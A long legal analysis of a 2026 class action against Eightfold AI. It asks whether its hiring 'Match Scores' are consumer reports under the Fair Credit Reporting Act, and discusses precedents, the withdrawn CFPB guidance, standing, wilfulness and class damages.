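The hardest case is when the data and arithmetic are right but the model is poor. Suppose it gives each of 100 applicants a 62 percent chance of success. If 62 succeed, the forecast was good, even for the 38 who did not, and Ana's rejection would not show that her score was inaccurate. If only 40 succeed, the model was overconfident, and it would be reasonable to call the scores inaccurate. But Ana could not discover this from her own file. The Equifax case does not help her much here, because the borrowers compared their scores with those the same system would have given them without the error, and did not need to show that the system predicted well.

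Fortunately for Kistler and Bhaumik, they can leave this problem alone, because their federal claim does not depend on accuracy.

### How close is the comparison with credit scores?

Fortune's *Job seekers suing AI hiring tool Eightfold allegedly compiling secretive reports* (2026) explained the lawsuit by comparing a Match Score with a credit score. The plaintiffs encourage the comparison by saying that Eightfold assembles data from many sources "much like a credit report". In one paragraph, they incorrectly call its product "credit reports".

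The two kinds of score have a lot in common. A credit score is also a forecast, usually of whether a borrower will repay. A model trained on the records of many past borrowers produces a number for one person. A formula generates that number and the lender can ignore it, but nobody thinks either fact exempts the credit bureau from the FCRA.

But a lender buys a credit score partly because it cannot see how the borrower has treated other lenders. If Ana's Match Score is based only on a CV the bank already has, Eightfold adds a judgement but no new facts. A credit score also predicts how the borrower will behave, whereas a Match Score largely predicts what recruiters will do. Everyone accepts that Equifax is a consumer reporting agency, but Eightfold disputes that it is one.

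The comparison shows that a number can be information about a person even when a formula produces it and it concerns the future, but it does not show that Eightfold is a credit bureau.

### Is the score a factor in hiring?

Eightfold lets recruiters hire whomever they like, so a recruiter could ignore Ana's 3 and interview her. This is a good argument that the software doesn't make the decision, but the Act doesn't require that it does. The information need only be "a factor" in the decision, and it is enough if the agency *expected* somebody to use it that way.

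In *Pappas v. City of Calumet City* (1998), which the LinkedIn plaintiffs relied on, the defendant told a credit reporting agency that it wanted a report on a man for employment purposes, then used it to investigate his company. The court held that the report was still a consumer report because the agency had expected the defendant to use it for employment. By that reasoning, a Match Score would not stop being a consumer report if a recruiter ignored it. Eightfold markets the score to help employers "surface best fits", so it should expect them to use it to choose people.

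Eightfold could also argue that Ana's 3 does not affect her "eligibility" for the job, because she remains on the list for anyone who scrolls down. The order would hardly matter if the bank had five applicants and a recruiter read all five applications, but with 500 applicants and a recruiter who stops at 3.5 stars, it determines who gets considered. Congress also defined employment purposes as "evaluating a consumer for employment", which describes a ranking of applicants quite well.

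Jon Polenberg, a Florida trial lawyer, makes a different objection in TechTarget: AI software only reacts when somebody activates it, for example by submitting a CV. He argues that the developer does not choose the person, start the evaluation or control what the employer does with the result, so the score is better seen as the employer's own output from a tool. This may help Eightfold on the separate question of whether it is an agency. But applied to the score itself, the same argument would mean that credit reports are not consumer reports, since a credit bureau also waits for an order, and the lender chooses the borrower and decides what to do with the report.

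### Sweet v. LinkedIn

Eightfold's most useful precedent on the definition of a consumer report is probably *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, in which Magistrate Judge Grewal considered another online product for assessing job candidates. Tracee Sweet applied for a hospitality job by sending her CV through LinkedIn. After an interview, the company told her she would get the job but soon called back to say it had changed its mind. The general manager told her that the company had checked some references, but Sweet had not supplied any.

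She later learned that the company might have found them through LinkedIn's Reference Search. This feature let paying subscribers look up any member and see two kinds of information:

- the member's name, with current and former employers;
- other people in the *subscriber's* network who might have worked at the same company at the same time, with their positions and dates.

The subscriber could then ask LinkedIn for an introduction to these people. LinkedIn told employers that they could "get the real story on any candidate", and it did not notify members when somebody ran a search on them.

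Sweet and three other job seekers sued LinkedIn under the FCRA, and Grewal dismissed their complaint on 14 April 2015. One of his grounds was that LinkedIn was not acting as a consumer reporting agency when it published members' work histories, which bears on whether Eightfold is such an agency. His other grounds concern the report itself.

Grewal held that the list of possible referees did not bear on Sweet's characteristics because it was about other people. Sweet's lawyers replied that a person's associates can be revealing, and gave the example of a finance applicant whose references included the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Grewal pointed out that the search did not show the applicant had ever known Madoff. The people on the list came from the employer's network, so the list revealed more about the employer's connections than the applicant's.

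This reasoning does not help Eightfold much, because a Match Score is about Ana, even if the software compares her with the bank's best analysts to calculate it. Grewal distinguished the cases that Sweet's lawyers cited, such as *Phillips* and *Ernst*, because they involved information about the subject of the report. Kistler and Bhaumik can therefore rely on those cases in a way that Sweet could not.

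He also held that LinkedIn did not expect employers to use the search results themselves as a factor in hiring. LinkedIn sold the results as a way to find people who could give feedback, which came later, in a telephone call. He reasoned that an employer could find a candidate's colleagues in a company telephone directory, and that this would not make the directory a consumer report. The definition does not cover every tool an employer might use to assess candidates.

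That last statement seems to favor Eightfold, but the company's product is not much like a telephone directory. A recruiter who sees 3 stars beside Ana's name doesn't have to call anybody for feedback on her, because the rating is itself feedback.

Grewal also ruled that LinkedIn members' work histories fell within an exclusion from the definition of a consumer report. This ruling is the most useful to Eightfold, although another trial judge's decision does not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers. The National Law Review noted that the Sweet plaintiffs could file another complaint, so the decision did not necessarily end their case.

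### The exclusion for a company's own dealings

Section 1681a(d)(2)(A)(i) excludes a report that is "solely as to transactions or experiences" between its maker and the consumer. If Ana's former employer tells the bank that she was always late, the Act doesn't treat the reference as a consumer report, because the employer is describing its own experience with her. Without this exclusion, the FCRA might apply to a shop that told a lender about its own customer's unpaid bill.

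The exclusion does not normally cover second-hand information. In an opinion letter that Grewal discusses, the FTC considered a former employer that gives its account of an employee to a credit reporting agency, which passes it to a new employer. The former employer's communication to the agency falls within the exclusion, but the agency's communication to the new employer does not, because the agency had no dealings of its own with the employee.

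LinkedIn seems to be in the agency's position when it publishes that somebody used to work at a hotel. The plaintiffs argued this, citing the FTC staff's view that a bank cannot claim the exclusion when it passes on what a customer wrote in a loan application about dealings with other companies. Grewal was not persuaded, reasoning that LinkedIn members post their work histories to share them, whereas bank customers do not fill in loan applications so that the bank will tell others.

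That difference is real, but it is not obvious why it matters to this exclusion. Congress based the exclusion on whose dealings the information describes, not on why the person disclosed them. A job at a hotel was a transaction with the hotel, regardless of why Sweet mentioned it on LinkedIn.

Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green suggested in the National Law Review that the court might consider this exclusion for Eightfold. If Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopts Grewal's reading, Eightfold can argue that applicants also submit their career information so that others will see it. MLex reported that Eightfold's motion to dismiss describes the product as software that analyses information consumers provide, which would fit that argument.

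Even then, the word "solely" limits the exclusion. If Eightfold added an outdated job title from another website to Ana's profile, that information would be second-hand and the exclusion would not apply. The bank's record of her earlier application would raise the same problem, because she dealt with the bank rather than Eightfold. Training data may be less of an obstacle. In *Salazar v. Golden State Warriors* (2000), a private investigator's report included a second-hand list of car owners, but the exclusion still applied because the list contained nothing about the plaintiff. Eightfold could make the same argument about the careers of other people in its model's training data.

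A score based on Ana's CV alone would still be hard to fit within the exclusion. Her CV describes her dealings with an accountancy firm and a retailer, not with Eightfold. The model then adds predictions of her next title and next employer, which are not transactions or experiences with anybody. Ana wanted the bank to read her CV, but she may not have wanted another company to rate it.

This exclusion is also in tension with Eightfold's main defence, which presents the company as a supplier whose customers analyse their own applicants. To use the exclusion, Eightfold would have to be "the person making the report" and have its own dealings with applicants. A defendant may argue both positions in the alternative, but each makes the other less convincing.

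### The exclusion for recruiters

Congress made a separate exclusion, in section 1681a(o), for certain communications by businesses that find workers for employers. The typical case is an employment agency that telephones Ana's old boss and tells the bank what he said. The exclusion applies only if:

1. the communication would otherwise be an *investigative* consumer report, which in federal law means one based on personal interviews;
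2. the business regularly finds workers for employers or jobs for people, and makes the communication to a prospective employer for that purpose;
3. nobody uses the communication for anything else;
4. the person consents before the business collects the information, and also before it tells the employer;
5. the business makes no enquiry that equal employment laws would forbid the employer to make;
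6. the business tells the person in writing that she may ask what is in her file, and answers such a request within five business days.

Eightfold appears to fail the first condition, because its software calculates a Match Score from documents and data without interviewing anyone who knows the applicant. Eightfold would also have to show that sorting people who have already applied to the bank counts as finding the bank a worker. It could argue this because it helps recruiters look for candidates, but an employment agency usually brings the employer somebody new.

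Eightfold would find the consent and notice conditions just as difficult to meet. Kistler and Bhaumik say they never authorised anyone to receive reports on them and never got a summary of their rights. If that is true, Eightfold could not use this exclusion even if a court treated it as a recruiter.

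## Does the withdrawn federal guidance still matter?

In November 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published guidance interpreting the FCRA in a way that supports much of Kistler and Bhaumik's case, but withdrew it six months later. The guidance never bound any judge, so its withdrawal matters less in court than it might seem. But the plaintiffs can no longer say that the Act's main federal regulator supports their interpretation.

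### What the Bureau wrote

*Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (CFPB Circular 2024-06, 2024) considered whether employers could use other companies' dossiers and scores on workers without following the FCRA. It answered "No", but then said only that the Act "often" governs such reports.

Most of the Bureau's examples concern people who already have jobs. It described companies that track workers' driving, count their messages, measure their keystrokes and take screenshots of their computers. Some companies turn such data into scores that predict who will leave or who might help organise a union. The Bureau said the same rules cover hiring, but it did not discuss software that compares a CV with a job description.

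In the withdrawn guidance, the Bureau told enforcement agencies to ask whether the employer uses the data for employment purposes and whether the report comes from a consumer reporting agency, meaning that its maker "assembled" or "evaluated" consumer information to produce it. A Match Score easily passes the first test. On the second, the Bureau wrote that a company could be assembling or evaluating if it "collects consumer data in order to train an algorithm" that scores workers for employers.

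This goes further than the usual idea of a credit bureau, which collects facts about Ana to report on Ana. A company that trains a model collects facts about millions of other people and uses what the model has learned from them to score her. The Bureau did not explain why that should count, but the Act's wording gives it some support. Congress referred to "information on consumers" and did not require all of it to be about the person in the report. Eightfold could reply that it anonymises personal data before training, so the training data are no longer information on anybody. The plaintiffs could answer that Eightfold has to collect the data before it can anonymise them.

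### The condition about outside data

The Bureau illustrated the point with a phone app that monitors transport workers' driving and gives companies scores. The Bureau wrote that the developer could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it "obtains or uses data from sources other than an employer receiving the report" to generate the scores. It gave other employers and public data as examples.

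The condition appears only in this example, not in the general sentence about training. But the example explains that sentence, so it makes sense to read them together. On that reading, a contractor that trained a model for one bank using only that bank's records would not meet the test.

The table applies the condition to Ana's application to the bank.

| Data behind Ana's score | Does it come from an outside source? |
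|---|---|
| The bank's own records | No, because the bank receives the report |
| Ana's CV | Probably not |
| A job title from LinkedIn, through the bank's account | Probably, because LinkedIn is the source |
| A job title that Eightfold finds on a public website | Yes |
| Other employers' past applicants, in the training data | Yes, if training counts as using data "to generate the scores" |

A driving app always gets its data from the driver. If the driver counted as an outside source, every such app would meet the condition, and the Bureau would have had no reason to include it. This suggests that Ana's CV doesn't meet the condition either, even though she is literally a source other than the bank.

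The last row could matter most because, if training data count, Kistler and Bhaumik could meet the condition without proving that Eightfold added anything to their own profiles. Proving that is the hardest part of their factual case. Eightfold would say that "to generate the scores" covers only the data used to score a particular person. The Bureau's wording allows either reading, though the plaintiffs' reading fits better with the preceding sentence about training.

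### The Bureau's answer to the software defence

In a footnote, the Bureau anticipated Eightfold's main argument. It wrote that a company could be a consumer reporting agency even if it only licenses a program to employers, "because the software provider furnishes the reports".

The FTC staff's 2011 report had taken a different view of software sellers. It repeated advice from 1997 about a program that let users combine reports from the three big credit bureaus and remove duplicates. The Bureau considered this advice outdated for much of today's software, because developers now maintain their programs continuously and often license a service instead of selling a finished product.

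That distinction is not very convincing. The FTC staff's reasoning depended on who assembled the data, and a seller doesn't start assembling its customers' data by issuing regular updates. The Bureau made a better argument in the same footnote, that a developer may assemble consumer information *to build* the software. Writing a program that removes duplicates didn't require collecting millions of career histories.

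The Bureau also distinguished *Zabriskie*, the Fannie Mae case, by citing Fannie Mae's special position in federal law and its purpose in making the software. That is a fair account of the decision, but it exposes a gap in the Bureau's two questions, neither of which directly addresses purpose. A judge who accepted everything the Bureau wrote about assembling and evaluating would still have to decide what Eightfold's purpose is.

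Finally, the Bureau wrote that the exclusion for a company's own dealings with a consumer does not apply when a report includes algorithmic scores of the kind it had described. That would help the plaintiffs against any argument based on *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, but the Bureau made the point in a single sentence and did not discuss that case.

### Did the Bureau reject its own reading?

The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave three reasons:

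1. It now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and it preferred to withdraw the documents while its staff reviewed them.
2. It was cutting its own enforcement back to what the law requires, so it had less need for guidance.
3. It did not think that anybody's reliance on the documents was a reason to keep them, partly because guidance is generally not binding.

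None of these is a reason to think the Bureau had misread the FCRA. The Bureau did complain that its guidance had "in many instances" adopted readings inconsistent with the statutes, and in a footnote it criticised a 2023 opinion on bank fees for account information. But it made no such criticism of the circular on hiring scores, and it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), from the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, also describes the withdrawal as a temporary measure during a review.

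The list of withdrawn documents also suggests that the Bureau was not judging them individually on their merits. It includes both a 2020 opinion on services that pay workers their wages early and the January 2025 document that rescinded that opinion because of flaws in its legal analysis.

The Bureau has been more explicit about another part of the FCRA. In May it also withdrew a 2022 rule under which the Act overrides only some state laws ("limited preemption"). In October, it took the position in *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that the Act generally does override state laws. So it was willing to replace an old reading of the FCRA with a new one. Eightfold might cite the October rule against the California claim, although that rule, like the circular, can't bind a judge.

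The CHRO Association's *What CHROs Need to Know About the Eightfold AI Lawsuit*, written for heads of personnel, lists the withdrawal among the software suppliers' arguments. The argument is legitimate but weak, because the Bureau stopped relying on its reading of the Act without saying that the reading was wrong, and the Act's definitions have not changed.

### How the plaintiffs use the circular

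Kistler and Bhaumik quote the circular in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* to argue that the Act covers new hiring technology, and they also rely on it as evidence of a wilful violation. They filed the complaint eight months after the circular was withdrawn but do not mention the withdrawal.

The plaintiffs also edit one of their quotations. The Bureau wrote about an app developer that provides "driving scores" to companies. The complaint replaces the developer with "a third party" and the word "driving" with empty brackets, which makes the Bureau seem to be discussing all kinds of employment scores. The edit adds little to their argument, because they also quote the general sentence about training, which isn't limited to driving. They keep the condition about outside data.

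Leaving out the withdrawal probably won't hurt the plaintiffs' legal argument, since Judge Gonzalez Rogers has to interpret the Act, not the circular. But Eightfold's lawyers can easily point it out, which would make the circular look less impressive than it does in the complaint.

### What such guidance can do in court

Even before the withdrawal, nobody could have sued Eightfold for breaching the circular. The Bureau wrote in it that its circulars do not "impose any legal requirements on external parties". The Bureau used circulars to tell other enforcement agencies, such as state attorneys general, how it read the law.

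Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, federal judges often had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court ended that rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The circular came out a few months later, so *Chevron* never applied to it. *Chevron* probably wouldn't have applied anyway, because the Bureau issued the circular as a policy statement, without the public consultation that formal rules normally require.

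Under *Loper Bright*, judges may still "seek aid from the interpretations of those responsible for implementing particular statutes". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) takes this quotation from a collection of guidance that the Bureau issued in January 2025. How much an agency's view should count depends on factors the Court set out in *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), including how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is, and whether its view is consistent with what it said earlier and later.

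The circular does only moderately well by these standards. The Bureau discussed the training of algorithms in one paragraph and put much of its reasoning about software in a footnote. It departed from the FTC staff's earlier position, but acknowledged this and gave reasons. Consistency is the circular's biggest weakness, because the Bureau stopped relying on it after six months.

NCLC, which writes legal manuals for consumers' lawyers, argues that the withdrawal makes little difference. It says the guidance is valuable for its analysis, which lawyers can use with or without citing the source. It adds that courts still occasionally cite FTC staff commentary on the FCRA that lost its official status in 2011. NCLC is right about the analysis. If training a model on other people's careers is a form of "assembling", that was true before November 2024 and is still true now. But NCLC also says that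 the expert agency's endorsement keeps most of its value. That seems too optimistic, because a judge is unlikely to learn how the responsible agency understands the Act from a document that the agency has told its own staff not to rely on.

The withdrawal probably matters more outside the courtroom. The Bureau said in the Federal Register that it did not intend to prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. Swift (2026) suggested in *'Workforce Intelligence' startup Eightfold sparks litigation over AI use for hiring* that the policy change between the Biden and Trump administrations may leave such disputes to the courts. That makes private suits like this one more important. The FTC and state authorities can still act, because the withdrawal of the Bureau's guidance did not change their powers.

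### The FTC's guidance from 2013

Kistler and Bhaumik also quote the FTC's *Background screening reports and the FCRA* (2013), the notice about apps that searched criminal records. Filiquarian Publishing sold the apps for 99 cents each, advertised them to people who were "hiring somebody", and later settled with the FTC. Filiquarian included a disclaimer that the reports were not for employment screening, but the FTC gave more weight to the advertisements. It accused Filiquarian and the related company that supplied the records of not checking who was using the reports and why, not having procedures for accuracy, and not giving the notices the Act requires.

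The year before, the FTC had sent a similar warning to the developers of six apps. It told them that if they had "reason to believe" customers were using their reports for hiring, they had to comply with the Act, whatever their disclaimers said.

The plaintiffs quote the FTC's remark that mobile apps were a "21st century twist" on an old message. They use it to show that the Act applies to new technology, but Eightfold does not dispute that.

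The FTC's use of advertising helps the plaintiffs more. The agency treated a company's marketing as evidence of what the company expected its customers to do, and Eightfold markets the Match Score for choosing whom to hire. The comparison helps the plaintiffs less on whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information. Filiquarian's customers were buying criminal records they did not already have, whereas Eightfold says it analyses what applicants and employers provide. And because the Filiquarian case ended in a settlement, no judge ruled on the FTC's theory.

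In the same post, the FTC described a consumer reporting agency as a company that "assembles *and* evaluates" information, but a judge has to follow the Act, which uses "or" instead of "and".

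## Can the applicants sue as a class, and what could they recover?

Kistler and Bhaumik could win every argument about the Act's definitions and still recover nothing. They must show the federal court that Eightfold injured them, and they can get statutory damages only if they prove that the violation was wilful. They can recover for anyone else only if the judge certifies a class. Wilfulness is probably the hardest of these to prove. Failing to show injury would not normally end the case, which would go back to the state court where it began.

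### Standing in federal court

A federal court can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), another FCRA case, Thomas Robins complained that Spokeo's website, which sold profiles of people, wrongly described him as an affluent married man with a graduate degree. The Supreme Court held that a "bare procedural violation" of a statute does not give anyone standing, and that even false information, such as an incorrect zip code, may be harmless. The case returned to the Ninth Circuit, which decided in 2017 that errors like those in Robins' profile could hurt a job seeker, so he could sue.

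The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to a class in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion had put alerts on the files of 8,185 people because their names resembled names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court held that this had harmed their reputations. The other 6,332 had no standing to sue over the alerts, because TransUnion had not given their files to any business in the period covered by the suit. The class also sued over the format of letters that TransUnion had mailed to them, but SCOTUSblog reports that only Ramirez had a right to sue for damages on those claims.

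The plaintiffs say Eightfold sends its scores to employers, which would put the applicants closer to the 1,853. But the harm in *Ramirez* resembled defamation, which requires a false or misleading statement, and neither Kistler nor Bhaumik has identified one. The Court also noted that defamation generally requires somebody to have read the statement, not just processed it. If the bank's recruiter looks only at applicants with 3.5 stars or more, perhaps nobody sees Ana's 3. The applicants whom the ranking hurts most could therefore have the most trouble showing that anyone read their scores. They could answer that the ranking kept recruiters from seeing their applications, which is a different injury from a damaged reputation.

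#### An applicant who cannot say what went wrong

The Ninth Circuit's *Dutta v. State Farm* (2018) is the most awkward precedent for Kistler and Bhaumik. Bobby Dutta applied to a State Farm hiring programme that excluded anyone whose credit report showed certain bad debts in the previous 24 months. According to Dutta, an employee called on 11 March 2014 to tell him that the company had rejected him and the decision was final. His copy of the report arrived three days later. He replied that it gave the wrong date for a debt on which he had paid nothing since 2010, but State Farm removed him from the programme the next day.

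The Ninth Circuit asked first whether Congress wrote the provision to protect a concrete interest, and then whether this breach harmed that interest or created a material risk of harm. Dutta passed the first step, since applicants have a concrete interest in keeping false credit information out of hiring decisions. He failed the second because he did not show how getting the copy of his credit report late had affected him. State Farm had submitted an employee's statement explaining why the report disqualified him, and he had not objected to the statement in time.

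Ana could pass this test. The recruiter overlooked her because of the mistake in her profile, so seeing the report before she was rejected might well have changed the result. Kistler and Bhaumik can't make that argument yet, because they don't know their scores or what was in their files. Their federal claim also concerns an earlier step, the missing employer certifications, so they have to argue that the missing certifications led to the missing notices and deprived them of a chance to correct their files. One of their allegations also matches an example the Court gave in *Spokeo* of a violation that may cause no harm: an agency fails to send an employer the required notice, but the information is entirely accurate.

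But Dutta lost after both sides had gathered evidence. On a motion to dismiss, the Kistler plaintiffs need only plausibly allege an injury, and Eightfold holds most of the records that would prove or disprove it.

#### Privacy as the injury

The plaintiffs may do better with an injury that doesn't depend on a mistake. They allege that Eightfold "invaded" their privacy and "intruded upon" their seclusion, language borrowed from older kinds of lawsuit that courts have long accepted. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Bultemeyer v. CenturyLink, Inc* (2019) gives this some support. The court held that the FCRA's ban on obtaining reports without an authorised purpose protects a substantive privacy interest, so breaching it was a concrete injury. But the decision is unpublished and not binding, and employers have an authorised purpose when they assess applicants.

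*Syed v. M-I* (2017), a binding Ninth Circuit decision, is closer to this case. An employer had combined the background-check disclosure with a waiver of the applicant's right to sue. The court inferred that Syed had not understood what he was signing, and held that losing the chance to withhold permission was a concrete injury. Kistler and Bhaumik say they received no disclosure at all. Eightfold could question whether they would have refused permission, given how much they wanted the jobs, but their allegation is probably enough to get past this stage.

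### Why Eightfold may not want to win on standing

A plaintiff's lack of standing usually helps the defendant, but Eightfold has to be more careful because it moved this case from state court to federal court. Federal law requires a judge to send a removed case back to state court if the judge finds, at any time before final judgment, that the federal court has no jurisdiction.

The Ninth Circuit enforced that rule in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016), another FCRA suit that the defendant had removed from state court. The trial judge found that the plaintiff had no standing and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit held that the judge should have sent it back to state court instead. A federal court that lacks jurisdiction can't decide who wins, and a state court may still be free to hear the claim.

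Plaintiffs who want to return to state court may dispute their own standing, leaving the defendant to defend it. In *Tailford v. Experian Information Solutions* (2022), the plaintiffs sought to return to state court by arguing that Experian had failed to show that they had standing. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and kept the case. The issue can also come up late. In *Soman v. Alameda Health System*, a dispute over background-check forms, a federal judge in the Northern District of California was still considering whether to send the case back to state court well after the parties had reported a settlement.

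MLex's summary of Eightfold's motion to dismiss does not mention standing, which is understandable. If Eightfold persuaded Judge Gonzalez Rogers that no one was injured, the case would probably return to state court in Contra Costa County, where the plaintiffs may not need to prove an injury.

Districts of the California Court of Appeal disagree about whether plaintiffs must show a concrete injury to bring FCRA claims in state court. The Fifth District held in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022) that they must, and Law360 (2023) reported that the California Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The First District rejected *Limon* on 4 June 2026 in *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc*, a suit over a trucking company's background-check forms. It noted that Congress offered "actual damages" or, for wilful violations, "damages of not less than $100", and did not require proof of loss for the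 second option. It also noted that Congress did not offer that option for negligent violations.

Contra Costa County is in the First District, so any appeal would go to the court that decided *Askins*. Trial judges may choose between conflicting appellate decisions, but they tend to follow their own district. *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) says that plaintiffs have brought more FCRA claims in state courts, or kept them there, since *Spokeo*.

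California law is even less of an obstacle. In *Yeh v. Barrington Pacific* (January 2026), more than 100 tenants sued over their landlord's background-check notices, although the landlord had accepted all of them and nobody alleged an error. *No Actual Harm Required* (Maatman, Riley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court let them sue under the ICRAA anyway. Another appellate district ruled the same way that month in a case against Walmart, and the California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Public Justice, a nonprofit law firm that supported the plaintiff.

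### Was any violation wilful?

The Supreme Court set the test for wilfulness in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007). The FCRA requires an insurer to notify a customer when it increases a charge because of a credit report. Safeco thought a new customer's first premium could not be an "increase", so it did not notify new customers. The Court held that Safeco had misread the Act but had not been reckless, because its reading had some basis in the text and no appeals court ruling or authoritative agency guidance had contradicted it.

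A violation is wilful if the company knew it was breaking the Act or was reckless about it. A company is reckless only if its reading of the Act was objectively unreasonable and it ran a risk of breaking the law "substantially greater" than that of a merely careless reading. If the reading was reasonable, it generally doesn't matter whether anyone at the company believed it at the time. This weakens the plaintiffs' point that, although Eightfold had lawyers, no evidence from the time shows it decided its conduct was lawful.

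The applicants' other allegations on wilfulness are also thin. In one, they repeat the Court's test almost word for word, which states a conclusion and not a fact. In another, they say that Eightfold knew it had to obtain certifications "if applicable", but the parties dispute whether the requirement applied to Eightfold.

#### The case that Eightfold's reading was reasonable

When Kistler and Bhaumik applied for their jobs, no court had decided whether software like Eightfold's makes its supplier a consumer reporting agency. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open in October 2026. In the nearest precedent, the Fannie Mae case, the court ruled for the software's owner. Two of the three judges there had at first accepted a reading very similar to Eightfold's, so it is hard to call that reading unreasonable, even though the court later replaced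 their opinion. FTC staff had also given a similar reading in 2011.

Lawyers for employers also saw the suit as a novelty. CDF Labor Law titled its 2026 article *AI Lawsuit Pushes the Boundaries of AI Litigation*, and the opinion piece in TechTarget argues that the plaintiffs are asking judges to settle a question that belongs to legislators. These views are partisan, but they suggest that Eightfold's position is at least an ordinary one among lawyers.

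#### The case that it was not

Kistler and Bhaumik can cite *Syed* in response. The employer in that case argued that its mistake was reasonable because no appeals court had ruled on waivers like the one at issue. The Ninth Circuit held that the violation was wilful anyway, because Congress had plainly said that the document must consist "solely" of the disclosure.

"Assembling or evaluating" is probably not as plain as "solely", at least when read with the rest of the definition, though the plaintiffs would say it is. There is little to argue about in "solely", but to meet the definition Eightfold has to be evaluating people "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports", and federal judges have disagreed about that phrase.

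The CFPB's withdrawn guidance is stronger support for the plaintiffs than Safeco's opponents had. In *Safeco*, the Court gave no weight to an informal FTC staff letter that barely discussed the question. The CFPB's guidance was an official statement that discussed algorithmic scores at some length. But the CFPB withdrew it after six months, before any of the applications for which Kistler and Bhaumik give dates. Other applicants in the class will have applied during those six months.

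The facts could still change this assessment. It is reasonable to think that the FCRA does not cover a program that compares a CV with a job description, but much less reasonable if the company also collects location data and social media posts about applicants and sells employers the results. If the plaintiffs prove their more serious allegations about data, they may prove wilfulness too. Otherwise Eightfold has the better argument on wilfulness, and could owe no federal damages even if the court rejects its reading of the Act.

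The plaintiffs' federal claim alleges only wilful violations, and they could not easily rely on negligence instead. The FCRA lets people recover actual losses from negligent violations, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Marino v. Ocwen Loan Servicing* (2020) that this also requires an objectively unreasonable reading of the statute. Under California's ICRAA, by contrast, an applicant can recover actual losses without proving that the breach was wilful.

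### Could one case cover everyone?

Few people would sue a company on their own for $100, so the federal claim is worth little unless the applicants can sue as a class. A federal judge can certify a class seeking damages only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ from member to member.

Eightfold's business practices raise some good common questions, such as whether it asked employers for FCRA certifications. If it never asked any of them, the answer is the same for an applicant to Starbucks as for one to PayPal. Wilfulness is also largely a common question, because Eightfold presumably read the Act the same way for all its customers. A jury could also award every class member the same amount in statutory damages, as the *Ramirez* jury did.

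Differences in the data are a bigger problem, because employers can connect different sources. If the judge decides that scoring people on their CVs is enough to produce a consumer report, these differences hardly matter. If a consumer report must include outside data, the applicants' lawyers would have to show which sources each employer used, and perhaps which applicants' profiles those sources changed. Kistler and Bhaumik might then be poor representatives for people who applied to companies with different settings.

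The judge could deal with some of this by certifying a separate subclass for each employer or product setting. The plaintiffs also suggest certifying a class to decide only whether Eightfold is liable, with individual hearings on damages afterwards. That might work for a few hundred people with large losses, but holding a million hearings over $100 each would be impractical.

Standing is another individual question. Under *Ramirez*, every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court, and the proposed classes include people who got the job. The Supreme Court did not decide whether plaintiffs must prove every member's injury before certification. The Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court adopts robust view of Article III standing limitations in TransUnion* (2021) predicts that the ruling will make certification much harder, and notes that the Court cited *Cordoba v.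 DIRECTV*, in which another appeals court reversed certification largely because of individual questions about injury. The law firm that runs the blog represented DIRECTV. The Ninth Circuit has been more lenient, holding in *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022) that a class may include some uninjured people as long as individual questions about who was injured do not outweigh the questions common to the class.

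In the discrimination suit against Workday, another judge in the same district has granted preliminary certification of a "collective", but the test for that is easier to meet than the test for certifying a class.

### The sums

Nobody outside Eightfold knows how many people the nationwide class would include. AI CERTs writes that the plaintiffs want to represent millions, but the plaintiffs give no such figure. The software scored almost a million applications to Morgan Stanley alone in one year, so a class of a million applicants is quite plausible, even though some people apply more than once.

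The Act allows $100 to $1,000 in statutory damages. The table shows what those amounts would total for two hypothetical classes, alongside two real cases against credit bureaus.

| Amount for each person | 100,000 people | One million people |
|---|---|---|
| $100, the minimum | $10 million | $100 million |
| $1,000, the maximum | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $4,921.10, the *Ramirez* award after the first appeal | $492 million | $4.9 billion |
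| About $25, the Equifax settlement | $2.5 million | $25 million |

The *Ramirez* figure includes punitive damages, which the FCRA allows for wilful violations on top of statutory damages. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit cut the punitive damages to $3,936.88 each, four times the statutory damages, before the Supreme Court removed most of the class. TransUnion had wrongly linked people to terrorism and had already lost a similar case, so a jury would probably award smaller punitive damages against Eightfold.

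The FCRA doesn't cap punitive damages, but the Constitution forbids grossly excessive awards. A judge might also reduce a billion dollars in statutory damages on that ground if most class members had lost little. But Eightfold could not avoid class certification just because the total is large. In *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010), which involved the same $100 to $1,000 range, the Ninth Circuit held that a judge may not refuse to certify a class because the damages look out of proportion to the harm.

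The plaintiffs say the statutory sum applies to "each violation". If that means each report, Kistler could recover up to $2,000 for two PayPal applications made on one day. But the Act makes a company that wilfully fails to comply "with respect to any consumer" liable to that consumer. The more natural reading of that wording is one award per person, at least for breaches of the same kind.

The $100 million Equifax settlement may be the best guide to what applicants would receive. It comes to about $25 per class member before legal fees, a quarter of the statutory minimum, because settlements are discounted for the risk that the plaintiffs would have lost.

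#### The $10,000 in California law

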